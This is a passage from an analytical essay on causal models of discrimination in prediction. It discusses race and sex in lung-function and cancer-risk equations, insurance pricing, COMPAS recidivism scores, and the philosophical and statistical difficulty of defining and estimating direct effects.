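Better measurement could make the choice unnecessary. Cystatin C is a blood protein that also indicates kidney function, and *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* cites evidence that estimates based on it do not depend on race or ancestry. This supports a practical objection to direct effects, that an institution allowed to use a stand-in has less reason to measure the real cause. Nolen credits the dispute over race with making cystatin C tests more common. But removing the attribute does not ensure that anyone will measure what it stood for.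 US professional bodies recommended the new creatinine equation instead because cystatin C tests are relatively expensive and not widely available.

Lung tests raise a further problem because race helps define what counts as a healthy result. A spirometer measures how much air a person can breathe out and how fast. Doctors compare the results with those of healthy people of the same age, height and sex, and until recently the same race. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* argues that race is a poor proxy for the likely causes of group differences, such as childhood pollution and nutrition. The direct effect of race on lung capacity may be real, but if pollution has damaged the lungs of many people in a group, comparing a patient with others from that group makes the damage look normal.

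*Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* points out that race is no substitute for genetic ancestry. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended a single lung function equation for everyone. It is a weighted average of the earlier race-specific equations, so it is neutral only in the sense that doctors no longer choose an equation by race.

Dropping race from the lung function equations changed many results. In *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, the new equation gave 621 Black patients (22.8 percent) a more severe classification and 7 a milder one. It gave 1,100 White patients (19.3 percent) a milder classification and 10 a more severe one. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* found a similar shift in a diverse clinic, with fewer normal results for Black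 patients and more for White and Hispanic patients. Madhusoodanan reports in *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator* that researchers estimate 3.2 million Americans would change category for obstructive lung disease, one of the conditions the test detects. The Department of Veterans Affairs expects a smaller impact.

These changes did not reduce accuracy. According to *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*, race-adjusted equations predict clinical events no better than race-neutral ones. The argument from accuracy therefore supports using race in diabetes screening but not in lung tests.

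### Insurance prices

Insurers defend pricing by sex by arguing that each customer should pay for his or her own expected claims. They add that equal prices may drive away the customers who cost less. Suppose that women with a certain profile cost €400 a year to insure and men with the same profile cost €600. With equal numbers of each, a single price of €500 covers the claims. If half of the women cancel over the price, the average cost rises to €533, and the insurer has to raise the price. This danger is greatest in voluntary insurance, since drivers who must have insurance can't simply cancel when the price rises.

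Even if this argument holds, it supports only a price difference that matches the difference in expected claims, here €200. A free direct effect could permit a larger difference. If the insurer may not use annual mileage, and men drive further, a free effect lets it charge every man for men's higher average mileage. A matched effect limits the price difference to the difference in expected claims between men and women who drive the same distance.

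The EU ban from *Test-Achats* rules out even an accurate difference. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) expresses the rule as a constraint on the price π for every risk profile x:

π(x, man) = π(x, woman)

This rule bans the direct effect of sex at every profile, so an average effect of zero is not enough. Insurers may still use true risk factors that correlate with sex. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of engine size, which affects the cost of claims even though men tend to drive more powerful cars. Under the guidelines, insurers may not use a driver's height or weight, which would serve mainly as a substitute for sex.

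The ban also gives insurers a reason to measure risk more closely. An insurer that can't charge men more has more to gain from recording how its customers drive, such as whether they drive late at night or brake hard. A careful man then pays less than he would if his price were based on the average for men. But the insurer has to monitor its customers, and some risks, such as how long a person will live, have no equally good measure.

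The direction of the effect also depends on the product. Women live longer on average, so sex-based pricing makes life insurance cheaper for them and a lifetime pension more expensive. An insurer that defends sex-based prices as accurate has to accept both results.

### Sex in predictions of re-offending

Women generally re-offend less often than men of the same age with similar criminal records. A risk score that ignores sex therefore tends to overestimate the risk for women and underestimate it for men. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this as a reason to let COMPAS take sex into account.

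A judge mentioned Eric Loomis's high COMPAS risk scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using a score that took account of his sex violated his right to due process. The court held that the use of sex promoted accuracy and did not serve a discriminatory purpose. It also found no proof that the judge had relied on sex, and said that courts may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

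The court reasoned that accurate scores benefit defendants as well as the justice system. This is true of a woman whose score would otherwise be too high. But taking sex into account raises the score of a man like Loomis, and he does not benefit from that the way a patient benefits from learning of a higher risk of diabetes. He also cannot decline his sentence the way a patient can decline a test. A man with the same record as a woman can object that he is treated as more dangerous because of what other men have done.

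Developers usually train risk scores on new arrests or convictions. If police are less likely to arrest women for the same conduct, part of the direct effect of sex on arrest reflects that leniency. A score that matches the recorded outcome would extend that leniency to future defendants. The argument from accuracy therefore supports at most an effect that matches actual re-offending, which nobody observes directly.

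The argument from accuracy is also hard to limit to sex. COMPAS does not take race as an input. Leaving race out loses little accuracy in the Broward County data, where the direct effect of race on re-offending was close to zero, but few people would want it included even if the effect were large. Anyone who accepts using sex but not race needs a reason other than accuracy, such as the history of racial discrimination by police and courts.

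### Data that mean different things for different groups

Sometimes the attribute improves predictions because another variable is less reliable for one group. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied predictions of colorectal cancer among 77,836 adults in the southern United States, 69 percent of them Black. A family history of cancer normally indicates a higher risk. Black participants were slightly more likely than White participants to develop cancer over the next ten years (1.5 percent against 1.3 percent), but less likely to report a family history of it (5.9 percent against 8.4 percent). They were also more likely not to know their family history, and earlier studies had found that medical records are less complete for patients who are not White.

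A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74 percent for White participants but did not raise them for Black participants. A race-blind model has to give family history the same weight for everyone, so it overweighted it for Black participants and underestimated their risk when they reported none.

Zink and colleagues then let the model use race and weight family history differently by race. The share of Black participants in the half of the sample with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1 to 74.4 percent. Predictions for both groups came closer to the actual rates, although the model ranked participants by risk only slightly better. If doctors screened the higher-risk half, removing race would exclude some Black patients whom the adjusted model would include.

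This result supports a direct effect that varies with the mediator, family history, which a single adjustment for race could not capture. Among people with no known family history, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of White participants. Among people with a known history, they had 0.78 times the odds, which is 1.38 multiplied by the model's interaction term, 0.564. Because the direct effect has opposite directions in the two groups, a model could match the average effect and still be wrong for both.

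Poor records account for only part of the effect. Zink and colleagues think that unequal access to screening and differences in environment also contribute to the 1.38. The pattern persisted when they checked whether education, income, insurance or other ways of coding family history could explain it. But unequal records are common. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* found differences by sex, race, ethnicity and language in the family histories of 522,105 primary care patients.

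Medical devices can cause the same problem. A pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, tends to read too high for patients with dark skin. If doctors apply one cutoff to everyone, a dark-skinned patient may have to reach a lower true oxygen level than a light-skinned patient before getting treatment. The bias lies on the mediated path from race through the reading to the decision, but a doctor who corrected the reading by race would cancel the bias by adding a direct effect of race on the decision.

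Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, estimated the effect of this path in two large intensive care datasets. Contrary to earlier work, they found little effect on how many patients received invasive ventilation. The effect on how long ventilation lasted was larger, though its size differed between the datasets. A biased measurement therefore doesn't always bias a decision to the same degree, so a correction needs evidence about the specific decision it would change. Race is also a crude stand-in for skin colour, and a blood sample gives a more accurate oxygen level for any patient. Correcting by race could also reduce the pressure on manufacturers to fix the device.

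The employer's example shows both the appeal of such corrections and the risk. Suppose the test understates the skill of everyone in group 1 by 4/3 of a point, and ratings depend only on true skill, T:

T = M + (4/3)A
Y = 1.5T + u = 2A + 1.5M + u

The direct effect, which equals 2, is then due entirely to the faulty test. The predictor 1.5M satisfies the ban on direct effects, but its prediction for an applicant from group 1 is 2 points lower than for an equally skilled applicant from group 0. The predictor 2A + 1.5M gives both applicants the same prediction. A supporter of the ban could accept the added 2A term as a correction, because the attribute has no direct effect once true skill is in the graph.

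Suppose instead that the test is accurate and supervisors add 2 points to the ratings of everyone in group 1 out of favouritism. The equation for Y and the data are the same as before. But now 1.5M predicts real performance, and a predictor that matches the direct effect of 2 reproduces the supervisors' bias. Coots and colleagues warn of this problem in medicine, where a difference in recorded disease may come from unequal diagnosis, and a model that uses race may then make the errors worse. Measures of accuracy can't reveal the mistake, because they compare the predictions with the same biased records. To choose between the two predictors, the employer needs evidence from outside the dataset, such as a second test of skill or ratings by supervisors who don't know each worker's group.

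## Is there a fact about which effects are direct?

The direct effect of 2 in the employer's example is what remains after the analyst has accounted for the mediators in the model, so it can have several explanations, and its size depends on which mediators the analyst measured. Some critics go further and argue that race and sex partly consist of the features that a causal model treats as their effects. If they are right, nobody can change race or sex alone, even in imagination, and the direct arrow has no clear meaning.

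### Adding a mediator

Suppose that members of group 1 have on average one more year of relevant work experience, W, and that ratings depend only on experience and the test score:

W = A + v
M = 2A + e
Y = 2W + 1.5M + w

Here v and w are independent noise terms with variances of 0.16 and 0.36. Substituting the equation for W into the equation for Y gives Y = 2A + 1.5M + (2v + w), and the term in brackets has a variance of 1. This is the original equation for Y. An analyst who records only group, test score and rating therefore sees the same data as before, but the direct effect changes with the list of mediators:

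| Mediators measured | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Test score | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Test score and experience | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each of the three direct effects is correct for the variables in its model. Suppose the ratings determine pay, and a regulator forbids any direct effect of the protected attribute on them. The supervisors would fail an audit that measured only the test score and pass one that also measured experience, although they rated everyone the same way.

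The list of mediators also affects which predictor the ban allows. If the employer has only the test score, it can use 1.5M, which has a gap of 3 between the groups and an expected squared error of 2. If it also records experience, it can use 2W + 1.5M, which has a gap of 5 and an error of 0.36. An employer that wants to keep the full gap and still pass an audit therefore has a reason to look for variables that mediate the group difference.

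The regulator could respond by adding the path through experience to the unfair set. This would make sense if supervisors had given members of group 1 the assignments that counted as experience. But the verdict would then depend on a judgement about experience rather than on whether the path was direct.

Di Stefano and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of inputs determines how much bias their method removes. Their correction shifts each group's expected rating by 1 point when the test score is the only input, but changes nothing when experience is included. Their rule that inputs must be relevant to the problem does not settle which inputs to use, because people can disagree about relevance.

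Better data would not settle every disagreement about which effects are direct. *Direct Effects* (Phenomenal World, 2020), an essay by the philosopher Lily Hu, considers the effect of race on wages, some of which arises because the labour market steers workers of different races into different jobs. One researcher might treat a worker's position in the labour market as a mediator, while another leaves it in the background, as we leave out oxygen when we say that a match caused a fire. They would then report different direct effects even though they agree about every cause.

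Hu warns that an analyst who keeps adding mediators can make the direct effect disappear, which would remove any grounds for complaining of discrimination. Adding a mediator can also reverse the effect's sign. In Berkeley's six largest departments, the direct effect of being a woman is −14 points if the graph contains only sex and admission. Adding the department, with men as the baseline, changes it to +7.

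Even plain prejudice can be modelled as a mediated effect if the causal graph is detailed enough. If a committee rejects women because it thinks they are less able, the analyst can add a node for the committee's opinion of the applicant, and the direct arrow from sex to admission disappears. Few people would accept this as a defence. A workable ban on direct effects therefore needs a rule about which variables can count as mediators. The rule might allow facts about the applicant but not the decision-maker's reactions to the applicant's sex.

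Another option is to define direct discrimination by its mechanism, such as racial animus, instead of as the effect left over after accounting for other variables. Hu points out that this definition does not depend on which variables are included, but that statistics cannot isolate animus. Researchers still have to subtract every other explanation they can think of and assume that animus accounts for the rest.

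### What a direct effect on COMPAS scores can mean

Unmeasured mediators matter a great deal in the Broward County records, the best-known dataset on algorithmic fairness. Plečko and Bareinboim used the dataset to estimate how COMPAS's predictions for white defendants would change if those defendants were not white but had the same criminal records. The estimated change was 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of ±2.96. For actual re-offending, it was −0.08 points, ±2.59. They concluded that the predictions "clearly violate" the doctrine of disparate treatment.

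Their graph has three mediators (juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the current charge) and two confounders (age and gender). They also list race among the variables that COMPAS uses, but other accounts of the tool contradict this. ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the investigation that made COMPAS controversial, reports that the developer, Northpointe, calculates the scores from 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records, and states, "Race is not one of the questions."

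The developer's documents support ProPublica on this point. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reproduce the documented formula for the risk of violent re-offending. It is a weighted sum of the defendant's age, age at first arrest, and three subscales for violence, work and education, and failure to comply with earlier court orders. The general score uses the same two ages and subscales for criminal involvement, work and education, and drug use. Neither formula contains race. Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) describes a separate scale for the risk of missing a court date, which is based largely on earlier failures to appear, criminal involvement and unstable housing.

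Outsiders can't check the program because Northpointe, now called Equivant, keeps the exact calculations secret. The company denies that the scores are biased. Its *Response to ProPublica* argues that the scales are equally accurate for Black and white defendants, but that is a separate question from whether race has a direct effect.

If the documents are right, changing a defendant's race and keeping all 137 answers fixed would not change the score. The direct effect on the score would be exactly zero. Plečko and Bareinboim got 6 points because they held fixed only a few facts from criminal records. Rudin and colleagues counted how many of the items behind each subscale they could reconstruct from public data:

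| Subscale | Score that uses it | Items available |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | General | 4 of 4 |
| History of violence | Violent | 8 of 9 |
| History of noncompliance | Violent | 3 of 5 |
| Work and education | Both | 0 of 12 |
| Substance abuse | General | 0 of 10 |

The 6 points therefore most likely come from the missing answers about work, education and drugs. Suppose two defendants have the same age and criminal record, but only one has a job. The formula gives the unemployed defendant a higher score. If unemployment is more common among non-white defendants, an analysis without employment data counts the difference as a direct effect of race. Northpointe's co-founder, Tim Brennan, told ProPublica that it is hard to build a score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out makes the score less accurate.

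Other explanations may contribute, since a count of prior offences is a crude summary of a criminal record and hidden common causes could distort the estimate. Some records also belong to the wrong person. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters matched scores to court records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75 percent of a sample of 400 cases.

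The 6 points are therefore weak evidence of disparate treatment and better evidence of a problem with the unmeasured items. The confidence intervals for the two direct effects do not overlap, so the score seems to differ more between white and non-white defendants with similar records than their re-offending does. A court or regulator could ask Northpointe to justify the weight given to its questions about jobs and schooling, which is legally a question about disparate impact.

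ProPublica's own regression has the same limitation. Among 6,172 defendants, it found that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences, the current charge and later re-offending. It had no data on employment, education or drug use. Rudin and colleagues also criticise it for assuming that age has a linear effect. ProPublica's published table instead uses three age bands, but this has a similar weakness, because defendants aged 26 and 44 fall in the same band.

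Rudin and colleagues tried to determine whether COMPAS depends on race by estimating the part of the score that depends on age and predicting the rest from criminal history, with and without race. For the general score, adding race reduced the typical error of their most accurate model from 0.520 to 0.506 points on the raw scale. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known.

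But groups can differ noticeably even when including group membership improves accuracy only slightly. Suppose two groups of equal size differ by 0.24 points at the same age and record, and nothing else in the model indicates group membership. Leaving it out would then increase the error by the same amount, from 0.506 to 0.520. Rudin and colleagues estimate that being about four years younger adds 0.24 points for a defendant under 33.

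### The argument that race and sex have no isolated switch

A researcher with all 137 answers could determine the direct effect on the COMPAS score. But Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue that more data cannot settle what counts as a direct effect of race or sex on how people treat each other.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to an assumption called modularity. It holds that each arrow in a causal graph represents a separate mechanism, which we could change without disturbing the others. Applied to Berkeley, their argument runs as follows:

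1. A direct effect of sex on admission requires a change in sex that leaves the department and every other mediator as it was.
2. Such a change makes sense only if sex is one thing and the mediators are separate things that it causes.
3. Sex is a social status as well as a set of bodily traits. Being a woman in a particular society partly consists of standing under certain norms and expectations, for example about which subjects suit women.
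4. Some of the supposed effects of sex are therefore parts of it. If we hold them fixed while we switch sex, we no longer switch the status that people actually have.
5. An analyst could avoid this by letting the node stand for bodily traits alone. But treating people badly because of a bodily trait with no social meaning would be merely irrational or mean. It would lack what makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong.
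6. No isolated switch therefore has an effect that we could identify with sex discrimination.

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) use colours to explain the problem in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*. We cannot turn a red object blue without also changing its shade, say from crimson to cyan. Being red does not cause an object to be crimson, so an arrow from colour to shade would be a mistake. If race is related to a person's name, schooling or neighbourhood as red is related to crimson, the arrows from race to those variables are mistaken too.

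The answer depends heavily on how many features belong to race or sex. On a "thin" view, a person's race consists only of appearance and ancestry, though society gives race its importance. On a "thick" view, it also includes social facts such as living conditions, culture and how others identify the person. The argument works only if the thick view is right. Opponents object that, on this view, people could change their race by moving to another neighbourhood or attending a different university. Mossé and colleagues reply that changing one feature need not change a person's race, and that other people limit how far anyone can choose it.

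Norms about suitable subjects may help define what it means to be a woman, but a woman who applied to mechanical engineering in 1973 was still a woman. A person's department can therefore vary while her sex stays the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's best reply is that her application did not mean the same thing to the committee as a man's. So few women applied to that department that a committee could have seen her as unusually determined or as out of place. Even with the department held fixed, the committee may have seen the two applications differently.

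If the argument succeeds, "direct" is the wrong label for any arrow from sex to admission. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would replace the causal graph with a diagram of what makes up the social group, and then debate how institutions should treat its members.

### Audit studies and perceived race

Audit studies do not establish that race can be changed in isolation, although they seem to. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictional résumés with randomly assigned names. As Mossé and colleagues recount, résumés with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, and a better résumé helped applicants with white-sounding names more. Randomisation ensures that the names caused the difference, but it does not establish that the effect of a name is the effect of race.

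Hu points out that such an experiment could reveal only a dislike of people called Jamal. If employers preferred Katies to Claires, nobody would infer discrimination against a group. We read the result for Jamal and Greg as racial discrimination because of what we already know about race. The experimenters also chose to match the applicants' résumés but not their favourite colours, because they believed that equal résumés deserve equal treatment and that favourite colours don't matter. Hu shares that moral view and accepts that the experiment is evidence of discrimination, but she denies that the experimenters derived that conclusion from a neutral rule about direct effects.

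The statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011 that researchers study the effect of perceived race instead of race. An experiment then changes what an employer or prosecutor believes about a person's race, so nobody has to imagine the person with a different race and life history. An applicant's schooling and a defendant's arrest record are already settled when the decision-maker forms this belief, so the researcher can hold them fixed. On this view, the direct path runs from perceived race to the decision, and the ban applies to that path.

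Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, reply that the proposal moves the problem into the decision-maker's mind. They imagine a society that believes in witches, where an anthropologist shows people a woman who waves a stick and mutters. Some viewers see her with a pointed hat and warts, others with a flat hat and no warts. If the hat affects how viewers understand the whole scene, the first group saw a witch casting a spell and the second saw a woman talking to herself, even though the anthropologist may think both groups saw the same act.

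Perceptions of race can work in the same way. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite experiments in which people were more likely to call a shove violent if a Black person did it, and others in which Black-sounding names led people to assume a lower income or a criminal record. A researcher who wants the full effect of perceived race should let these assumptions vary with the name. A researcher who gives employers the same information about income and criminal records removes part of that effect. There may be a good reason to do so, but it would be a view about which differences in treatment are fair.

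The same information can also mean different things for defendants of different races. Suppose, with invented numbers, that police make an arrest for one in five offences by Black people and one in ten by white people. Two earlier arrests then suggest about 10 offences by a Black defendant and 20 by a white one. A prosecutor who knows this and charges both at the same rate treats people with the same arrest record equally, despite the difference in their likely conduct. If the prosecutor instead charges white defendants with that record more often, a standard analysis would find a direct effect of race against white defendants.

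Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this to a study by Johann Gaebler and colleagues, who found that prosecutors in one jurisdiction charged Black and white people at similar rates when their charges, arrest histories and other recorded details matched. Gaebler and colleagues took this as evidence that perceived race had little effect on charging. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann respond that the finding shows an absence of discrimination only if prosecutors ought to treat people with the same number of arrests alike. They want researchers to state and defend this kind of assumption, but do not reject such studies.

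The experimental result holds despite this criticism, since employers called back fewer applicants with Black-sounding names, whatever those names made them think. But the criticism does undermine the idea that the direct effect is what remains after a researcher controls for everything else. An employer might reject Jamal because they assume he is poor. If a graph shows this assumption as a mediator, the effect is indirect, yet the employer has still used his race against him. A ban on the direct path should therefore cover beliefs that the decision-maker infers from race, and treat facts stated in the application separately.

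### Signals of race

The philosopher Naftali Weinberger defends causal models in another way. Mossé and colleagues summarise Weinberger's proposal (2022), in which race stays in the graph and a name is a signal that race influences. An audit study changes the signal as if the applicant's race had changed, and so reveals the effect of race along one path:

race → name → callback

Modularity holds on this graph if a name is a sign of a person's race and not part of it.

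The effect that an audit study measures is indirect, despite its usual label, because the name lies between race and the callback. If a decision-maker learns a person's race only through signals such as name, appearance and accent, every influence of race on the decision passes through one of those signals, so race has no direct effect. A criterion that forbids only the direct path would then allow an employer to reject everyone called Jamal. To prevent this, the set of unfair paths has to include those through signals.

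Mossé and colleagues object that Weinberger must treat every feature that might be part of race, including education, wealth and social subordination, as a signal. Race would then consist of little beyond appearance and ancestry. This amounts to the thin view, which the critics reject from the start. Weinberger replies that in a narrow experiment, a name may be isolated enough from other features for modularity to hold approximately. Mossé and colleagues doubt this because a name can change how an employer reads the rest of the résumé.

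The proposals based on perception and on signals also differ when the decision-maker is mistaken about someone's race. Suppose an employer rejects a white applicant because he wrongly believes the applicant is Black. Perceived race caused the rejection, so this is a direct effect under Greiner and Rubin's approach. Weinberger is less sure that it is racial discrimination. But the employer acted for the same reason as he would have if the applicant were Black, so a criterion for judging his conduct should treat the two cases alike.

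### Race at a higher level of description

Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested in 2016 that race is a "bundle of sticks" and that researchers can study it by changing one stick at a time, such as a name or a neighbourhood. Mossé and colleagues develop this idea into a two-level model. The lower level contains the features that make up a person's race, and the higher level contains race and the outcome. A mapping called an alignment specifies which combinations of features count as which race.

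Their example is a bird trained to peck at anything red. A lower-level model has crimson, scarlet, cyan and turquoise as causes of pecking, and a higher-level model has red and blue. The alignment assigns crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. Mossé and colleagues call the models causally consistent if changing the shade and then translating the result to the higher level gives the same result as translating first and then changing the colour. These models are consistent because the bird reacts in the same way to every shade of red.

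The model avoids the modularity problem because race and its parts never appear in the same graph. Nobody can change race without changing some of its parts, but this is no more troubling than being unable to change a colour without changing its shade. Saying that race caused an employer's decision means that changing the features that make up race would have changed the decision.

The alignment determines what counts as direct. Suppose that belonging to group 1 in the employer's example partly consists of having the schooling that raises test scores. The score then changes whenever the group does, and the effect of the group on ratings in the higher-level model is 5. If schooling is not part of group membership, the score is an ordinary mediator and the direct effect is 2. Both figures come from the same data, so the employer has to choose between them by deciding what group membership consists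 of.

Causal consistency is also much less plausible for race than for the bird's colours. Replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" on a résumé changes the race an employer is likely to infer, and so does replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university. The two changes may have quite different effects on callbacks. If they do, there is no single effect of race, and researchers have to decide how much weight to give each change. Mossé and colleagues accept that this decision is partly moral, but they think it is largely an empirical question whether the features that make up race have similar enough effects for race to be useful as a cause.

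Researchers also have to decide which people to compare. Suppose a man and a woman with identical résumés attend job interviews, both wearing skirts and make-up. With only one level, holding clothing fixed implies that clothing is not part of gender, which is odd if the experimenters want to study gendered standards of dress. With two levels, they can accept that clothing is part of gender and still hold it fixed, because they want to compare women who follow those standards with men who do not. The experimenters would learn little about how the employer treats men in suits.

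Counting mediated paths as unfair does not avoid this choice. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019), also by Hu, imagines a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school. His white counterpart could be a student at the same school with the same 3.7, a student there with a 3.9 (adjusting for the racial gap within the school), or a student at a nearby mostly white school with a 3.82 (adjusting for the national gap). Both gaps are real, so the causal facts do not determine which to use. The same problem arises whenever Chiappa and Gillam's correction replaces a person's score with the one they would have had in another group.

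Hu accepts that causal diagrams can inform moral judgements but doubts that they add much, because people would revise any diagram whose results seemed unfair to them. The Berkeley case suggests otherwise, since moral reflection on the overall admission rates could not have revealed that the gap came mainly from which departments women applied to.

Mossé and colleagues also use their model to separate two meanings of the claim that race caused worse treatment. Attribute discrimination means that the person would have been treated better if their race had been different, and norm discrimination means that they would have been treated better if society had given their race a different meaning. The paper leaves open which one matters more. In the employer example, the test for attribute discrimination changes A and keeps the equation M = 2A + e. The test for norm discrimination replaces the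 2 with another number, which could happen if the practices that give one group better schooling ended. A criterion that sorts the paths from A into fair and unfair ones takes the equations as given, so it can only address attribute discrimination.

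## What must be known to estimate the effect under each choice?

After choosing the mediators and the unfair set, an analyst still has to estimate the effect from data. This is much easier for an effect on a model's prediction than for an effect on a recorded outcome. For recorded outcomes, the difficulty also depends on whether the analyst labels the direct path fair or unfair.

### Effects on a known model's predictions

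An auditor who knows the model f(A, M) can compute the controlled direct effect of A on the prediction, f(1, m) − f(0, m), at each value m of M without any causal assumptions.

To average these differences into a natural direct effect, the auditor must also know how common each value of M would be if everyone had A = 0. If A and M have no hidden common cause, this is the distribution of M in group 0. A hidden common cause of M and the recorded outcome does not bias the estimate here, because the calculation does not use the recorded outcome.

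The task becomes harder when a rule compares the prediction with the outcome, as the business necessity test does:

| Rule for the prediction | What the developer must estimate |
|---|---|
| No direct effect at any value of M | Nothing |
| An average direct, indirect or total effect of zero | The effect of A on M |
| An indirect effect equal to the outcome's | The effect of A on M and the indirect effect on the outcome |
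| A direct effect equal to the outcome's | The effect of A on M and the direct effect on the outcome |

A rule that permits a direct effect matching the outcome is therefore among the hardest to check. Even a rule that bans the direct path requires causal knowledge if the indirect effect must keep its original size. To justify 1.5M instead of 2M, for example, the employer has to know how test scores affect ratings.

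### Effects on a recorded outcome

For a recorded outcome, the analyst has to estimate the effect from data. Let C stand for the measured common causes of A, M and Y, such as a defendant's age. Averaged over the whole population, the formula that Zhang and Bareinboim derive becomes

NDE = Σ over m and c of [E(Y | A = 1, m, c) − E(Y | A = 0, m, c)] × P(m | A = 0, c) × P(c)

This is the weighted average from the Berkeley example, worked out separately for each value of C. It equals the natural direct effect under five assumptions:

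1. Consistency: a person's recorded outcome is the one they would have if A and M were set to their actual values.
2. A has no hidden common cause with M or Y.
3. M and Y have no hidden common cause.
4. Overlap: every combination of M and C that occurs in group 0 also occurs in group 1.
5. Cross-world independence: among people with the same C, Y(1, m) is independent of M(0).

Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, state the second, third and fifth together under the name sequential ignorability.

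Even when overlap holds, the data can include too few people from one group to estimate the effect precisely. Only 25 women applied to Berkeley's department 2, which received 21 percent of the men's applications. The standard error of those women's admission rate is about 9 points. Weighted by the 21 percent, that alone adds about 2 points of uncertainty to a direct effect of 7 points.

The fifth assumption is the strangest because it links two incompatible worlds. Y(1, m) is what would happen to a person as a woman, and M(0) is the department the same person would choose as a man. Shpitser (2012), in *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding*, explains that this makes the assumption untestable. It holds if the hidden factors in the equations for M and Y are independent, but that independence must also be assumed.

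The formula can give the wrong direct effect. In an invented university with two departments, every applicant is better at one of the two subjects. Men apply in their better subject. Women apply at random, because their schools steered them without regard to talent. The committees admit men by lot, with a 50 percent chance, and admit women only if they applied in their better subject. Each department then admits half of its male applicants and half of its female applicants, so the formula gives a direct effect of zero. But if the committees treated the men as women, they would admit every man, because all the men applied in their better subject. The true natural direct effect is therefore 50 percentage points.

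An experiment that assigned sex and department at random would produce an admission rate of 50 percent in all four combinations, so it would not reveal the mistake. The university can correct the mistake by recording the hidden trait, each applicant's better subject, and including it in C. The formula then gives the correct 50 points.

### Who is in the data

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, argue that the second assumption can fail for sex when a dataset covers only part of the population, even though the usual graphs contain no cause of a person's sex. Suppose that others discourage women from applying to law school, so women need more ambition than men to apply. Female applicants will then be more ambitious on average than male applicants, even if ambition is equally common among all women and men, so ambition, a hidden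 factor, will depend on A within the data.

Fawkes and colleagues derive a test for this problem and apply it to Adult, the census dataset on income. Women are only 0.475 times as likely as men to be in it. If the hidden factors were independent of sex within the data, no type of woman could have a chance of inclusion above 0.475. But the dataset includes everyone in the census who meets fixed conditions, such as working more than zero hours and earning more than $100 a year, so a woman who meets them is certain to be included. The hidden factors are therefore not independent of sex within this dataset.

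Chiappa and Gillam ran path-specific experiments on the Adult dataset, as did Nabi and Shpitser. Fawkes and colleagues conclude that the effects in those experiments are not guaranteed to be identifiable, but this does not establish how large the error is. The Berkeley records have the same weakness because they cover only applicants.

### How the label changes the target

If both paths are unfair and the rule concerns their combined effect, the analyst needs only the total effect:

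TE = Σ over c of [E(Y | A = 1, c) − E(Y | A = 0, c)] × P(c)

The mediator does not appear in this formula, so nobody has to measure it. Hidden common causes of M and Y do not bias the estimate, and the cross-world assumption is unnecessary.

Now suppose the analyst decides that the direct path is fair after all. The target becomes the natural indirect effect:

NIE = Σ over m and c of E(Y | A = 0, m, c) × [P(m | A = 1, c) − P(m | A = 0, c)] × P(c)

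Permitting one more path means the analyst now has to measure M, rule out hidden common causes of M and Y, and assume that Y(0, m) is independent of M(1). The overlap condition also reverses, so at Berkeley, men must have applied to every department that women applied to.

The difference in what must be known grows when there are several mediators. In the pulse oximeter study, Zhang and colleagues could have estimated the total effect of race on ventilation from patients' race, outcomes and condition before admission. To isolate the path through the oximeter, they also needed the distribution of oxygen readings given the other measurements, and the distribution of those measurements given race. Their formula is also valid only for some arrangements of the causal arrows between the mediators.

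The total effect is enough only for a rule about averages. Counterfactual fairness applies to each person, so it requires both M(0) and M(1) for the same person, and the data contain only one of them. The employer could calculate the other value from M = 2A + e. Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues (2021) object in *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* that methods of this kind assume additive noise, which many real processes do not have.

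### The recanting witness

Some path-specific effects are impossible to estimate even without hidden common causes. Suppose group membership influences schooling (R), and schooling influences hiring both directly and through a test score. Including the direct path, the graph has three routes from A to Y:

A → Y
A → R → Y
A → R → M → Y

Suppose only the path from A through schooling and then the test score to hiring is unfair. To compute its effect, we have to set the test score to what it would be with the schooling the person would have had under A = 1, R(1), while schooling's direct influence on hiring stays at its value under A = 0, R(0). This requires knowing how R(0) and R(1) are related in the same person.

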